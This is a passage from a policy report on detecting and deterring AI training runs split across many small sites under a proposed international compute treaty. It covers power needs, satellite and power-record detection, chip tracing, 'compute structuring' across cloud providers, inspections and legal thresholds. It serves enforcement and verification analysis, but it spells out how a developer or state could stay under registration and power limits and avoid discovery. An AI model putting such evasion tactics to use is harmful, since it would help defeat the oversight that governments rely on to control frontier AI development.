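Withholding new power equipment does not affect existing electricity supplies. A government could close a large industrial plant and give its power connection to a data centre. Epoch AI mentions an aluminium smelter in Bahrain that draws 1.6 gigawatts, more than almost any AI campus.

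Restricting a country's total electricity is much harder to justify. The coalition would have to cut off fuel, imported power or generating equipment for the whole country, and the government could protect its data centres by rationing households and other industries.

### The power needed for 10²⁶ FLOP

Rahman's largest simulated run reaches 10²⁶ FLOP of local-equivalent compute with 4,706 sites of 16 H100s each, or about 75,000 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Doubling that to allow roughly for cooling and the rest of the server gives 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The whole run would then draw about 105 megawatts and each site about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast charger for an electric car.

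The 1.4-kilowatt figure may be too low. Epoch AI doubles a chip's power to estimate the server's power, then adds 10% for other computing equipment and 35% for cooling and electrical losses. This gives 2.1 kilowatts per H100, or about 157 megawatts for the run. But the chips in this run draw less power than busy chips because they spend most of their time waiting for data.

For comparison, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at Colossus 2, the second-largest AI data centre in November 2026, can draw 946 megawatts, excluding cooling. With the 40% that Epoch AI normally adds for such sites, the total is about 1,300 megawatts, around 12 times as much as the simulated run.

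The run needs so little power largely because it lasts 740 days. Finishing in 100 days would take at least 7.4 times as many chips, which would need about 780 megawatts and some 35,000 sites.

Ten larger sites would use far less power. Rahman's results for 7 and 34 sites suggest that ten would need about 1.9 times the compute of a single site. A state might need less, because it could connect its sites with better links than Rahman assumes. The table compares the three arrangements for 10²⁶ FLOP. It uses 1.4 kilowatts per chip and Rahman's assumption that H100s calculate with 8-bit numbers.

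| Arrangement | H100s for a two-year run | Total power | Power per site | Total power to finish in 100 days | Energy for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 2,000 | 2.8 MW | 2.8 MW | 21 MW | 50 GWh |
| Ten sites | 3,800 | 5.3 MW | 0.5 MW | 39 MW | 95 GWh |
| 4,706 sites | 75,300 | 105 MW | 22 kW | At least 780 MW | 1,900 GWh |

Splitting the run between ten sites cuts the power needed at each one by about four-fifths but nearly doubles the total power. With 4,706 tiny sites, the total is 38 times what a single site would need. Efficiency losses account for a factor of only 2.5, and the rest comes from chips waiting on slow connections.

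The single-site row matters most for the proposed restriction. Even in a 100-day run, one site needs only 21 megawatts to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft treaty's compute limit. A campus limited to 100 megawatts could reach nearly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time, about seven times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. A haven would not need to split a run of this size across sites to stay within the power limit.

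To keep a single site below 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, the coalition would have to limit the site's power to about 200 kilowatts. By Epoch AI's figures, one rack of 72 GB200 chips draws 196 kilowatts with cooling, and at 30% of its rated 8-bit speed it would perform 9.3 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days. A large supermarket can draw as much power as that rack, so no workable restriction on electricity could enforce the treaty's limit.

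### Where a campus limit starts to matter

A training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, frontier-scale in late 2025, would need about 620 megawatts at one site for 100 days. A 100-megawatt limit would prevent that run or stretch it to almost two years.

If splitting the run across ten sites raised its power needs 1.9-fold, it would need about 1,200 megawatts in total, or 118 at each site. If the increase were only 1.25-fold, as Charles and colleagues' measurements with eight replicas imply, each site would need 78 megawatts. The haven might have to add a few sites to stay under the limit, and it would need 25% to 90% more electricity. The limit would make the run more expensive but wouldn't stop it.

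If the limit were lowered to 25 megawatts, such a run would need some 30 to 60 sites. Many power companies already treat loads of that size as large. Lorica cites an analysis of 55 utility pricing plans, half of which set the threshold for a large customer at 25 megawatts or less. But factories and hospitals use the same kinds of transformers and generators as a small data centre, so withholding this equipment would hurt many other users.

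### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design

With enough fibre between sites, a developer can train across them in the ordinary way, as Nvidia did, and avoid the losses of low-communication training. Epoch AI worked out a design for doing this with 10 gigawatts of power, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply.

The design places data centres next to existing gas plants that stand idle much of the time. The plant with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, has almost 800 megawatts available because it runs mainly when demand peaks. The article's text and list of plants give 23 sites, although its subtitle gives a dozen. The larger number is correct because the 23 plants together have 10.03 gigawatts of spare capacity, whereas the 12 largest have only 6.3.

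The imagined run uses 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP over 100 days to train a mixture-of-experts model. The model has 72 trillion weights, 4 trillion of which are active for each token. Epoch AI checks the network as follows.

1. The model reads 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which makes about 1.8 million updates.
2. Fitting these into 100 days leaves 4.8 seconds for each update.
3. If synchronisation is to add no more than 5% to the run, it must take less than about 250 milliseconds.
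4. The gradient contains 72 trillion × 16 bits, or about 1.15 million gigabits. At 6 million gigabits per second, it takes roughly 190 milliseconds to send.
5. The signal needs another 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 km of fibre, so the total is within the limit.

The delay is therefore at most five days in 100. It could be shorter if the sites kept computing while they sent data. Epoch AI puts the cost of the network at $410 million, with $290 million for laying fibre and $120 million for switches. That is under 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, excluding chips.

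The cost estimate appears to leave out the optical transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. The design would need about 345,000 of them if each carried 800 gigabits per second. At $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion, or less than 4% of the construction cost. For comparison, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft alone had signed fibre deals worth over $10 billion.

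Those transceivers give enforcers a reason to consider power and networking restrictions together. A haven that can buy them in bulk can get around a local power limit with hardly any increase in its total electricity use, while a haven that can't must rely on low-communication training, which uses more power.

Epoch AI nevertheless expected companies to build the largest single campuses they could before spreading a run over many sites. Long links add points of failure, the software is more complicated, and laying fibre across several states requires many permits. A single campus is also a safer investment, because it can run any training method that works across distant sites, while a future method might need more communication than distant sites can manage. Epoch AI thought that companies would prefer to join campuses mainly for clusters of over 10 gigawatts, and that each campus would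 still have hundreds of megawatts or more.

### What companies have built since

Companies have continued to build larger campuses, but they have also begun connecting them sooner than Epoch AI expected. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest in November 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, so no company had come close to 10 gigawatts on one site.

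In late 2025, Microsoft connected its Fairwater campus in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Epoch AI estimates that Atlanta alone has 636 megawatts for computing equipment and computing speed equivalent to 769,000 H100s. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated optical network for AI and 120,000 miles of new fibre laid across the United States in a year.

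Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company had to spread the work over several places because of the availability of land and electricity. It doesn't identify a model trained across both campuses, so it is better evidence of the company's plans than of how well such training works.

Meta has done more in practice, though over shorter distances. It joined many buildings around New Albany, Ohio, into one cluster and used the cluster's first phase to train the Muse models (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, *Inside Prometheus*, 2026). The cluster has hundreds of thousands of chips, and Meta plans to reach about a million. The cluster's network spans over 100 km, according to Lorica. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives the capacity between two regions as 16 to 48 million gigabits per second, about three to eight times what Epoch AI's design would need on each link.

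Google started earlier. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) described four Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, three about 15 miles apart and the fourth about 50 miles away, and expected them to form a gigawatt-scale cluster by 2026. In *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, Shilov (2026) reports that these limits are now pushing the largest clusters in general beyond a single data centre.

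These projects show that a local shortage of power no longer caps the size of a training run for companies that can buy fibre. They are weak evidence about small sites, because most of the campuses have hundreds of megawatts each. Their owners also still compete for the largest single power supplies they can find. Microsoft's Wisconsin campus is due to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, which would make it the largest that Epoch AI tracks.

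### Which havens the restrictions would affect

A haven with a weak grid but scattered spare capacity gains the most from splitting a run. Suppose it has ten towns that can each spare 4 megawatts but no single site that can supply 40. By splitting the run across the towns, it could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in about 100 days, using some 28,000 H100s. Without distributed training, the run would be limited to one town's 4 megawatts and take more than 500 days. A local power limit would have slowed this haven considerably before low-communication methods existed, but it now has little effect.

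Spare capacity isn't always available where the haven wants to put a site, though. Lorica cites a simulation of San Francisco in which two hypothetical AI sites totalling 11 megawatts overloaded a transformer. In another model, a 25-megawatt site near Houston had spare power at night but almost none on summer afternoons. A haven could handle shortages like Houston's by pausing sites at busy times, as Decoupled DiLoCo allows. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts of new data centres if those centres cut their use for about 22 hours a year. A poor country's grid might need much longer pauses, and idle chips lengthen the run.

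Power restrictions hardly affect a haven with ample electricity and its own electrical industry. China shows how chips can be scarcer than electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 170 megawatts for Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which computes as fast as 81,000 H100s. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.8 at Microsoft's Atlanta site, or about 1.0 with cooling. Chinese chips therefore seem to need at least twice as much power for the same computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's computing capacity at only 7% of Colossus 2's, and Huawei could not close that gap by supplying the same chips with more electricity.

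National power supply could limit AI training in a small country that has many chips. Suppose its grid averages 500 megawatts and the government can divert 65 megawatts to AI. That would power about 46,000 H100s. Those chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two years on one site. Spread over ten sites, they would achieve the equivalent of about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In Rahman's simulation, 2,880 tiny sites with the same total number of chips reach 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a thirty-fifth of the single-site figure.

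A country that small would probably run short of chips before it ran short of power. A haven with 10,000 H100s needs only about 14 megawatts to run them, which many small countries could free up by closing a few factories. The coalition would have to cut the country's electricity drastically to stop the training, and civilians would suffer long before it stopped.

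## Detecting a training run spread over many sites

Researchers using public satellite images can reliably recognise an AI data centre that draws about 10 megawatts or more, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary buildings. However, a run spread over many small sites needs at least as many chips as a single-site run, and more premises, deliveries and staff. As the sites shrink, an enforcer has to rely less on images and more on records and informants, and a hostile government can do more to block access to those than to images.

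### Satellite images and power records

Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings in a satellite image. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares how sites of different sizes would look from above and in an electricity company's records.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
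| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of businesses in the United States alone |

A site with 10,000 chips stands out because it has a row of cooling towers beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower at all. A site at the draft treaty's registration limit, with 16 H100s drawing about 22 kilowatts, would be much harder to notice than any in the table.

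The 10-megawatt limit comes from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The test had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

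Thermal images show whether a site is running. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a 3.5-metre-resolution commercial satellite image in which the cooling systems and transformers of a large bitcoin mine appear warm. The Pulitzer Center published an investigation that used 25 years of satellite images to identify a heat island around a telecom company's data centre in Uruguay. In both cases the observers already knew which site to examine.

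Epoch AI's *Data Centers* combines images of data centers with building permits and knowledge of how companies build them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI used the state of one site's gas turbines and Elon Musk's public statements to conclude that 110,000 chips were operating there. By November 2025, the sites on Epoch AI's map held an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI was looking for the largest sites, so a government making a full search could find many more.

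False alarms become a serious problem when screening for small sites. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1% of the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 100 kilowatts, inspectors would have 100 to 300 false leads, not counting any supermarkets or cold stores it also flagged. According to Rahman, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. At that rate, checking the false leads would take 6 to 17 years.

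Power records can narrow the list, because data centres draw a steady load day and night while most commercial buildings do not. The enforcer needs the electricity company's cooperation to see these records, and aircraft that could take closer pictures need permission to enter the airspace. Only satellites work without the host government's consent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends them as one of several methods.

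### Sites that someone has tried to hide

The 10-megawatt limit is for sites that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think an enforcer could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 H100s.

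*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined whether a state could use 100,000 H100-equivalents to train a frontier model in an underwater data centre, which might seem the hardest kind to find. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a severe obstacle. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1-405B was interrupted about once every three hours, and many common network faults need a technician to unplug or clean a part by hand.

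Building an underwater site would also attract attention. The sealed hulls require much the same skills and shipyards as full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can build. About 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables an underwater site needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues conclude that satellites and ship tracking would be most useful during construction and maintenance, and that heat would rarely reveal a working site. They consider sites underground or inside industrial buildings more likely than underwater ones. Splitting the run across several underwater sites would still give the enforcer opportunities to detect it, since each site would need its own cable and repair visits.

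Sensors that pick up vibration from fans and compressors can help detect underground sites. They have to be close to the suspected location, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

### Purchases and payments

Investigators can use purchase records to trace chips at sites of any size, because somebody has to pay for every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

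The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates in its proposal for a US–Chinese agreement that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips by inspecting large data centres and following the manufacturers' customer records. The group's *Additional research for Plan A* describes its model of covert projects as a best guess and says team members had different intuitions about it.

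Even if an enforcer accounted for 98.5% of the 20.2 million chips, about 300,000 would still be missing. Rahman's largest simulated run, with 4,706 sites, needs a quarter of that number, and the smallest run that breaks the draft treaty's limit needs 32. The missing chips would probably belong to many different owners, most of whom would have no interest in a banned run, so 300,000 is an upper bound on what one violator could hold. Still, an enforcer cannot treat a nearly complete count as proof that nobody is training a banned model.

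Financial investigators can look for the spending instead. The 625-site run in the same simulations needs about $441 million of hardware, and Rahman considers private purchases on that scale easy to detect in a market economy. Banks already look for customers who split a large payment to avoid a reporting rule, and investigators could examine chip purchases the same way. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a proposal modelled on anti-money-laundering checks, mentions a tool that searches Ukraine's public procurement records to estimate how much computing power the country has.

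These methods work much better against large runs than small ones. A $1.6 million purchase, enough for the two-site run that breaks the treaty limit, would not stand out in the accounts of a university or a medium-sized company. A government can also buy through its own agencies and keep the records secret, although foreign sellers still have their own records of the sales.

### Compute structuring

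A developer can also rent chips and divide a training run among several cloud providers so that no single provider sees enough activity to report. This is called compute structuring, after the banking offence of dividing up deposits to avoid reporting. Kryś and colleagues warn that low-communication methods make it much more practical.

Cloud providers already record most of what an investigator would want. For billing and maintenance, they track which chips a customer uses and for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power they draw. Ansari describes a proposal in which each provider adds up a customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal limit. The provider would not have to look at the customer's code or data.

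Providers have to share their customers' totals to detect a training run split among them. At 40% of its rated speed, an H100 needs about 700,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit. Suppose every provider must report any customer who uses more than half that many chip-hours. A customer who rents 175,000 chip-hours from each of four providers reaches the limit without triggering a report. If the providers send their totals to a common office, the office sees all 700,000. It could also see that the four accounts have the same ultimate owner, or that they rented the same type of chip over the same months.

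The common office would need reliable identity checks, because four accounts under unrelated names would look like four customers. Software that recognises training from power use and network activity might help find such accounts. In one set of tests, such software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But Ansari reports that accuracy falls when a run is spread over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers trying to evade detection.

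Some researchers think monitoring companies and data centres would be enough to detect a distributed training run. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, so governments could follow those companies' chip purchases and have cloud providers share information. They also expected each site to still be too large to hide and the fibre between sites to require conspicuous construction.

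This argument remains strong for the largest runs but is weaker for a treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a customer could reach with 1,000 H100s in about a month. Fibre construction is also a less reliable sign of a multi-site run now that low-communication methods can use existing connections.

Provider records may be available even from inside a haven. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and warned that a country may not control a data centre on its own soil if a foreign company runs it. A coalition could require its own companies to report on the sites they operate abroad. The haven could then seize those sites, but doing so would itself be a clear warning.

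### Staff and informants

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers", or ways to check that countries follow rules on large-scale AI. Each layer could provide evidence of a violation largely without the others.

| Layer | What it involves | Needs access to the chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep trustworthy records of their work | Yes |
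| Network taps | Added devices copy and check the data passing between chips | Yes |
| Physical sensors | Added devices measure power use and similar signs, which inspectors compare with declared work | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | No |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | No, but they need access to people |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and computer intrusion | No |

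The first three layers are useful at sites that an enforcer already knows about and can enter. For hidden sites, the enforcer depends mainly on information from people. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and searches for undeclared sites as supplements to the six layers, partly because decentralised training makes such searches harder. They expect whistleblower programmes to keep working even if a run uses many small clusters.

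Large AI projects involve many people who could disclose the work. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Anyone running a secret project would try to use fewer people, and AI systems that can do engineering work make this easier. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still have to lead the project and look after the hardware.

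Spreading a run over many sites adds to the maintenance work. Rahman's 625-site run uses 31,250 A100 chips. If they failed as often as the H100s in Meta's Llama run, about once per 50,000 chip-hours, the network would have about 15 failures a day. Technicians could fix some remotely, but others would require a site visit. Each technician, landlord or delivery driver would know a little about the project, though many might not realise what the machines were doing.

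Rahman proposes rewards for reporting unauthorised training, like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in 2026, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. A reward programme for reporting unauthorised training could start immediately because it needs no new hardware.

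MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that the large workforce, chip tracking and inspections would make a secret network very unlikely to survive. That argument assumes tens of thousands of sites. In Rahman's simulations, 34 sites are enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and two are enough to reach the treaty limit. A handful of trusted people could look after two sites. MIRI's confidence is reasonable for very large networks that stay within the 16-chip limit at every site, but not for the smallest violations.

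### Rahman's ratings

The next table gives Rahman's ratings of five measures and the main reasons for each rating. The ratings are expert judgements, since no enforcer has yet tried these measures against a banned training run.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | More sites need more staff, but one country's programme cannot easily reach insiders in another |
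| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | One site may contain evidence of the others, but the run can survive losing it |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | A distributed run needs more chips in total, but many existing chips cannot report their location |
| Registration based on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | The rule makes a run more expensive without making it impossible |
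| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Slow connections raise the cost, but a state can provide its own |

Rahman rates internet traffic monitoring very low against both private groups and states. Rahman recommends every measure in the table except the bandwidth caps.

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that an enforcer suspects. The medium rating against states makes sense for a country that has joined the agreement and admits inspectors. Inspections cannot directly find anything in a country that turns inspectors away. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do, but a country that never joined has not promised to let inspectors in.

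Governments have resisted intrusive inspections before. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, the only category that required them, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Small AI sites present a similar problem because an outside observer cannot determine what they are doing.

### How the number of sites changes the odds

Dividing a run into smaller sites makes each one harder to find but gives the enforcer more chances. If each of n sites has the same chance p of discovery, and the discoveries are independent, the chance of finding at least one is

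1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each site independently has a 0.5% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one is 1% for two sites, 16% for 34 and 96% for 625. The 0.5% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the true figure.

The formula also shows how well a developer would have to hide the smaller sites for splitting to reduce the risk of discovery. Suppose a single large site has a 90% chance of discovery. Dividing it into 34 sites lowers the chance that the enforcer finds any of them only if each has less than a 6.5% chance of discovery. With 625 sites, each must have less than a 0.37% chance.

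Running for a shorter time does not necessarily help the developer. If a site has a 0.5% chance of being discovered over two years, it has about a 0.125% chance over six months. But finishing in six months takes at least four times as many chips, so with sites of the same size, the developer needs at least 2,500 of them instead of 625. The chance of at least one discovery stays at 96%, and the extra construction and deliveries would raise it further. The shorter run does leave the enforcer less time to act. In a two-year run, the enforcer has a 79% chance of finding at least one site in the first year.

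The least realistic assumption is that the sites' chances of discovery are independent. The sites in one network probably have similar buildings, equipment and security, so a method that fails at one may fail at all of them. Suppose the enforcer's methods have a 50% chance of working, which would give each site a 1% chance of discovery, and a 50% chance of not working at all. Each site's average chance of discovery is still 0.5%, but the chance of finding at least one of the 625 sites drops to about 50%.

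Finding one site may not lead to the others. The table adds the assumption that each discovered site has a one-in-five chance of exposing the network.

| Assumptions | 34 sites | 625 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Finding at least one site, independent discoveries | 16% | 96% |
| Finding at least one site, methods work half the time | 14% | 50% |
| Exposing the network, independent discoveries | 3% | 46% |
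| Exposing the network, methods work half the time | 3% | 36% |

Links between sites can also help the enforcer. The same supplier may have delivered to all of them, and the same person may pay the rent. An informant near the centre of the project could reveal every site at once, however small each one is. The formula also applies to staff. If each of 287 people, the number OpenAI listed for GPT-4, independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report would be 76%. A government that selects loyal staff and watches them closely could make this chance far lower.

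### Proving what a site was doing

Finding a small group of chips does not prove that anyone has broken the agreement. MIRI points out that the owner of a site below the registration limit could deny doing anything wrong. Such chips also have many legitimate uses.

Inspectors who can examine the machines have a better chance of detecting a distributed run. With DiLoCo, a single small site may contain the whole model as of the last synchronisation. Training records would show how much text the model had been trained on, and inspectors could use that to calculate the compute used. Finding the same model at two sites would connect them. If a site held only one stage of a pipeline, inspectors would have only part of the model, but they would know that the rest was elsewhere.

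Inspectors can collect this evidence only if they get in before the owner removes it and have the right to examine code and weights. An enforcer with only a satellite image or an informant's description may be confident about a site's purpose but still be unable to convince another government.

### Stopping a run that survives lost sites

If each of the 625 sites has a 0.5% chance of discovery, the enforcer should expect to find about three. Closing them would remove about 0.5% of the run's computing power, and with a fault-tolerant method such as Decoupled DiLoCo, the remaining sites would continue training. Even closing half the sites halfway through would lengthen the run by only about 50%, or slightly less because training with fewer replicas wastes less compute.

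Any remaining site with a complete copy of the model can supply the weights to restart the run, so an enforcer would have to find every copy to undo the training already done. A run with two sites is much easier to disrupt than one with many, since closing one site halves its computing power, but it is also much less likely to be found.

Rahman advises inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time. An enforcer that discovers one site therefore has a reason to trace payments and suppliers before acting, although the run continues in the meantime. Finding the run's coordinator may do more to stop the run than closing sites, but Kryś and colleagues warn that there might be no obvious way to shut down a fully decentralised run.

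### The three kinds of haven

A state that trains a model itself can keep out inspectors, withhold power records and punish informants. The enforcer must then rely on satellite images, its own intelligence services, foreign sellers' records and people who leave the country. How useful the images are depends on how many chips the state has. If it divided 100,000 H100s equally among eight sites, each would have 12,500, enough for satellites to detect the site reliably if nobody hid it. With 10,000 H100s, each site would have 1,250 and could look like a hospital or a supermarket from above. The enforcer would then learn more by counting the chips that entered the country than by searching for buildings.

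If a government protects a firm merely by declining to investigate it, whistleblower rewards and financial investigations could work nearly as well as Rahman rates them for private groups. If the government actively shields the firm, Rahman's lower ratings for states are a better guide. The coalition can still penalise the firm's foreign partners on evidence that would not satisfy a court in the protecting state.

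A group with sites in several countries is the most exposed to detection. Police in member countries can obtain power and cloud records, question staff and search premises, and each additional country adds an authority that might notice something. These authorities would have to share what they know quickly, or each would see only a few unremarkable machines. Sites in a haven might keep the run going after police had closed all the others.

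If the host government protects the sites, finding the run does not stop it, but it does give the coalition evidence to show other countries. That evidence may help the coalition agree on sanctions and cut off replacement chips and parts. By estimating how many chips are involved, the coalition can also judge how soon the run could finish, and so how long it has to negotiate or apply pressure. Because the run can survive the loss of individual sites, that pressure has to make the government end the training.

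## Rewriting thresholds and chip controls for distributed training

Most existing and proposed limits on AI training already apply to runs split across many sites, because they count the computation used to train a model wherever it happens. The rules for registering hardware are weaker, because they often count only the chips in one place or on one fast network, and regulators need those rules to find unreported runs. Better definitions would close some of the gap in member countries, but against a haven the coalition depends more on controls that follow each chip.

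### How existing definitions treat a split run

In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation under Executive Order 14110, the 2023 US order on AI (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have to report every training run above 10²⁶ operations, and every cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second and had links of more than 300 Gbps between its machines. The order itself had set the link speed at 100 Gbps (Mayer Brown, 2024).

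A cluster that fast has about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision, or 100,000 at 16-bit. Under the proposal, a company could legally have joined ten clusters of 45,000 H100s with 100 Gbps lines and reported none of them, although it would still have had to report a run above 10²⁶ operations on those chips. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note to the US Code on CounselStack. A later order in the Federal Register (2025) told officials to review all actions taken under the revoked one.

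The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower limit of 16 H100-equivalents and defines a cluster more broadly. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbps, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Two sites with 16 H100s each therefore become one cluster of 32 when they train a model together, however slow the link between them. The draft also forbids members from breaking up clusters to avoid registration or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Splitting a run across small sites in a member country would clearly be illegal, but inspectors could not show that the sites formed a cluster until they learned what the chips were doing.

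The thresholds in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to the compute used to train a model, wherever the chips are. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this counts the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the total as cumulative. A developer therefore cannot stay below California's threshold by dividing the training into stages.

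| Rule | What it counts | How a run over many small sites could escape |
|---|---|---|
| US proposal, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second, with links above 300 Gbps | In law, if slower links join the sites |
| US proposal, training | More than 10²⁶ operations | Only in practice |
| Draft treaty, clusters | More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or working together | Only in practice |
| Draft treaty, training | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Only in practice |
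| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Only in practice |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later changes | Only in practice |

Compute thresholds may be easy to escape in practice. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on developers to report their own compute, and that none has an independent technical way to check the figures.

Splitting a run across sites can push it over a legal threshold that it would otherwise stay below, because the laws count all operations, including those that a distributed run wastes. Rahman's simulated 625-site run performs about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations to match the quality of a single-site run that uses 3.8 × 10²⁵. The distributed run would exceed the threshold in California's SB 53, while the single-site run would not. Few developers would split a run across small sites to avoid SB 53 anyway. By Rahman's figures,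 fines under the law go up to $1 million, whereas small-site hardware for 10²⁶ FLOP of local-equivalent compute costs $3.8 billion.

Some legal gaps exist regardless of where training takes place. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to improve a model without crossing a training threshold, such as training it on a larger model's outputs or letting it compute for longer when it answers. For reinforcement learning, a rule should also specify whether the operations used to generate answers count toward the threshold. In INTELLECT-2, these operations made up more than four-fifths of the computing. The draft treaty counts reinforcement learning as training. It also sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate the agreement, which matters for a haven that starts from a published model.

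None of these definitions binds a haven that stays outside the agreement. The US proposal would have covered American companies' foreign branches, so an American firm training in a haven would have had to report, but the haven's own firms would not have. A coalition could use the definitions mainly to police its own territory and to specify what its companies may not sell, host or help to build.

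### Why a limit on each site is not enough

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents partly because a single site of that size would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, which they considered impractically slow. This estimate assumes 8-bit calculation and chips running at half their rated speed. If n such sites work together and their links keep up, the time falls to about 2/n years, so ten sites would need about ten weeks. The site limit therefore fits the training limit only when small sites work alone.

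The coalition could lower the limit, and Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as an option. Halving the limit would at least double the number of sites in a given run. However, Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find, so inspectors would be likely to miss the extra sites. A lower limit would also cover more universities and small companies.

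### Counting memory as well as speed

Rahman proposes a second limit, on the fast memory attached to the chips, because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A site would have to be registered if it had more computing speed than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of this memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Fifty A100s, an older Nvidia chip, are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes, so they can hold a model about three times as large.

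The next table shows how many chips an unregistered site could have under each rule, calculated from the speeds and memory sizes Rahman lists.

| Chip | Limit on speed only | Memory at that limit | Limits on speed and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 1,280 GB | 16 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 50 | 4,000 GB | 16 |
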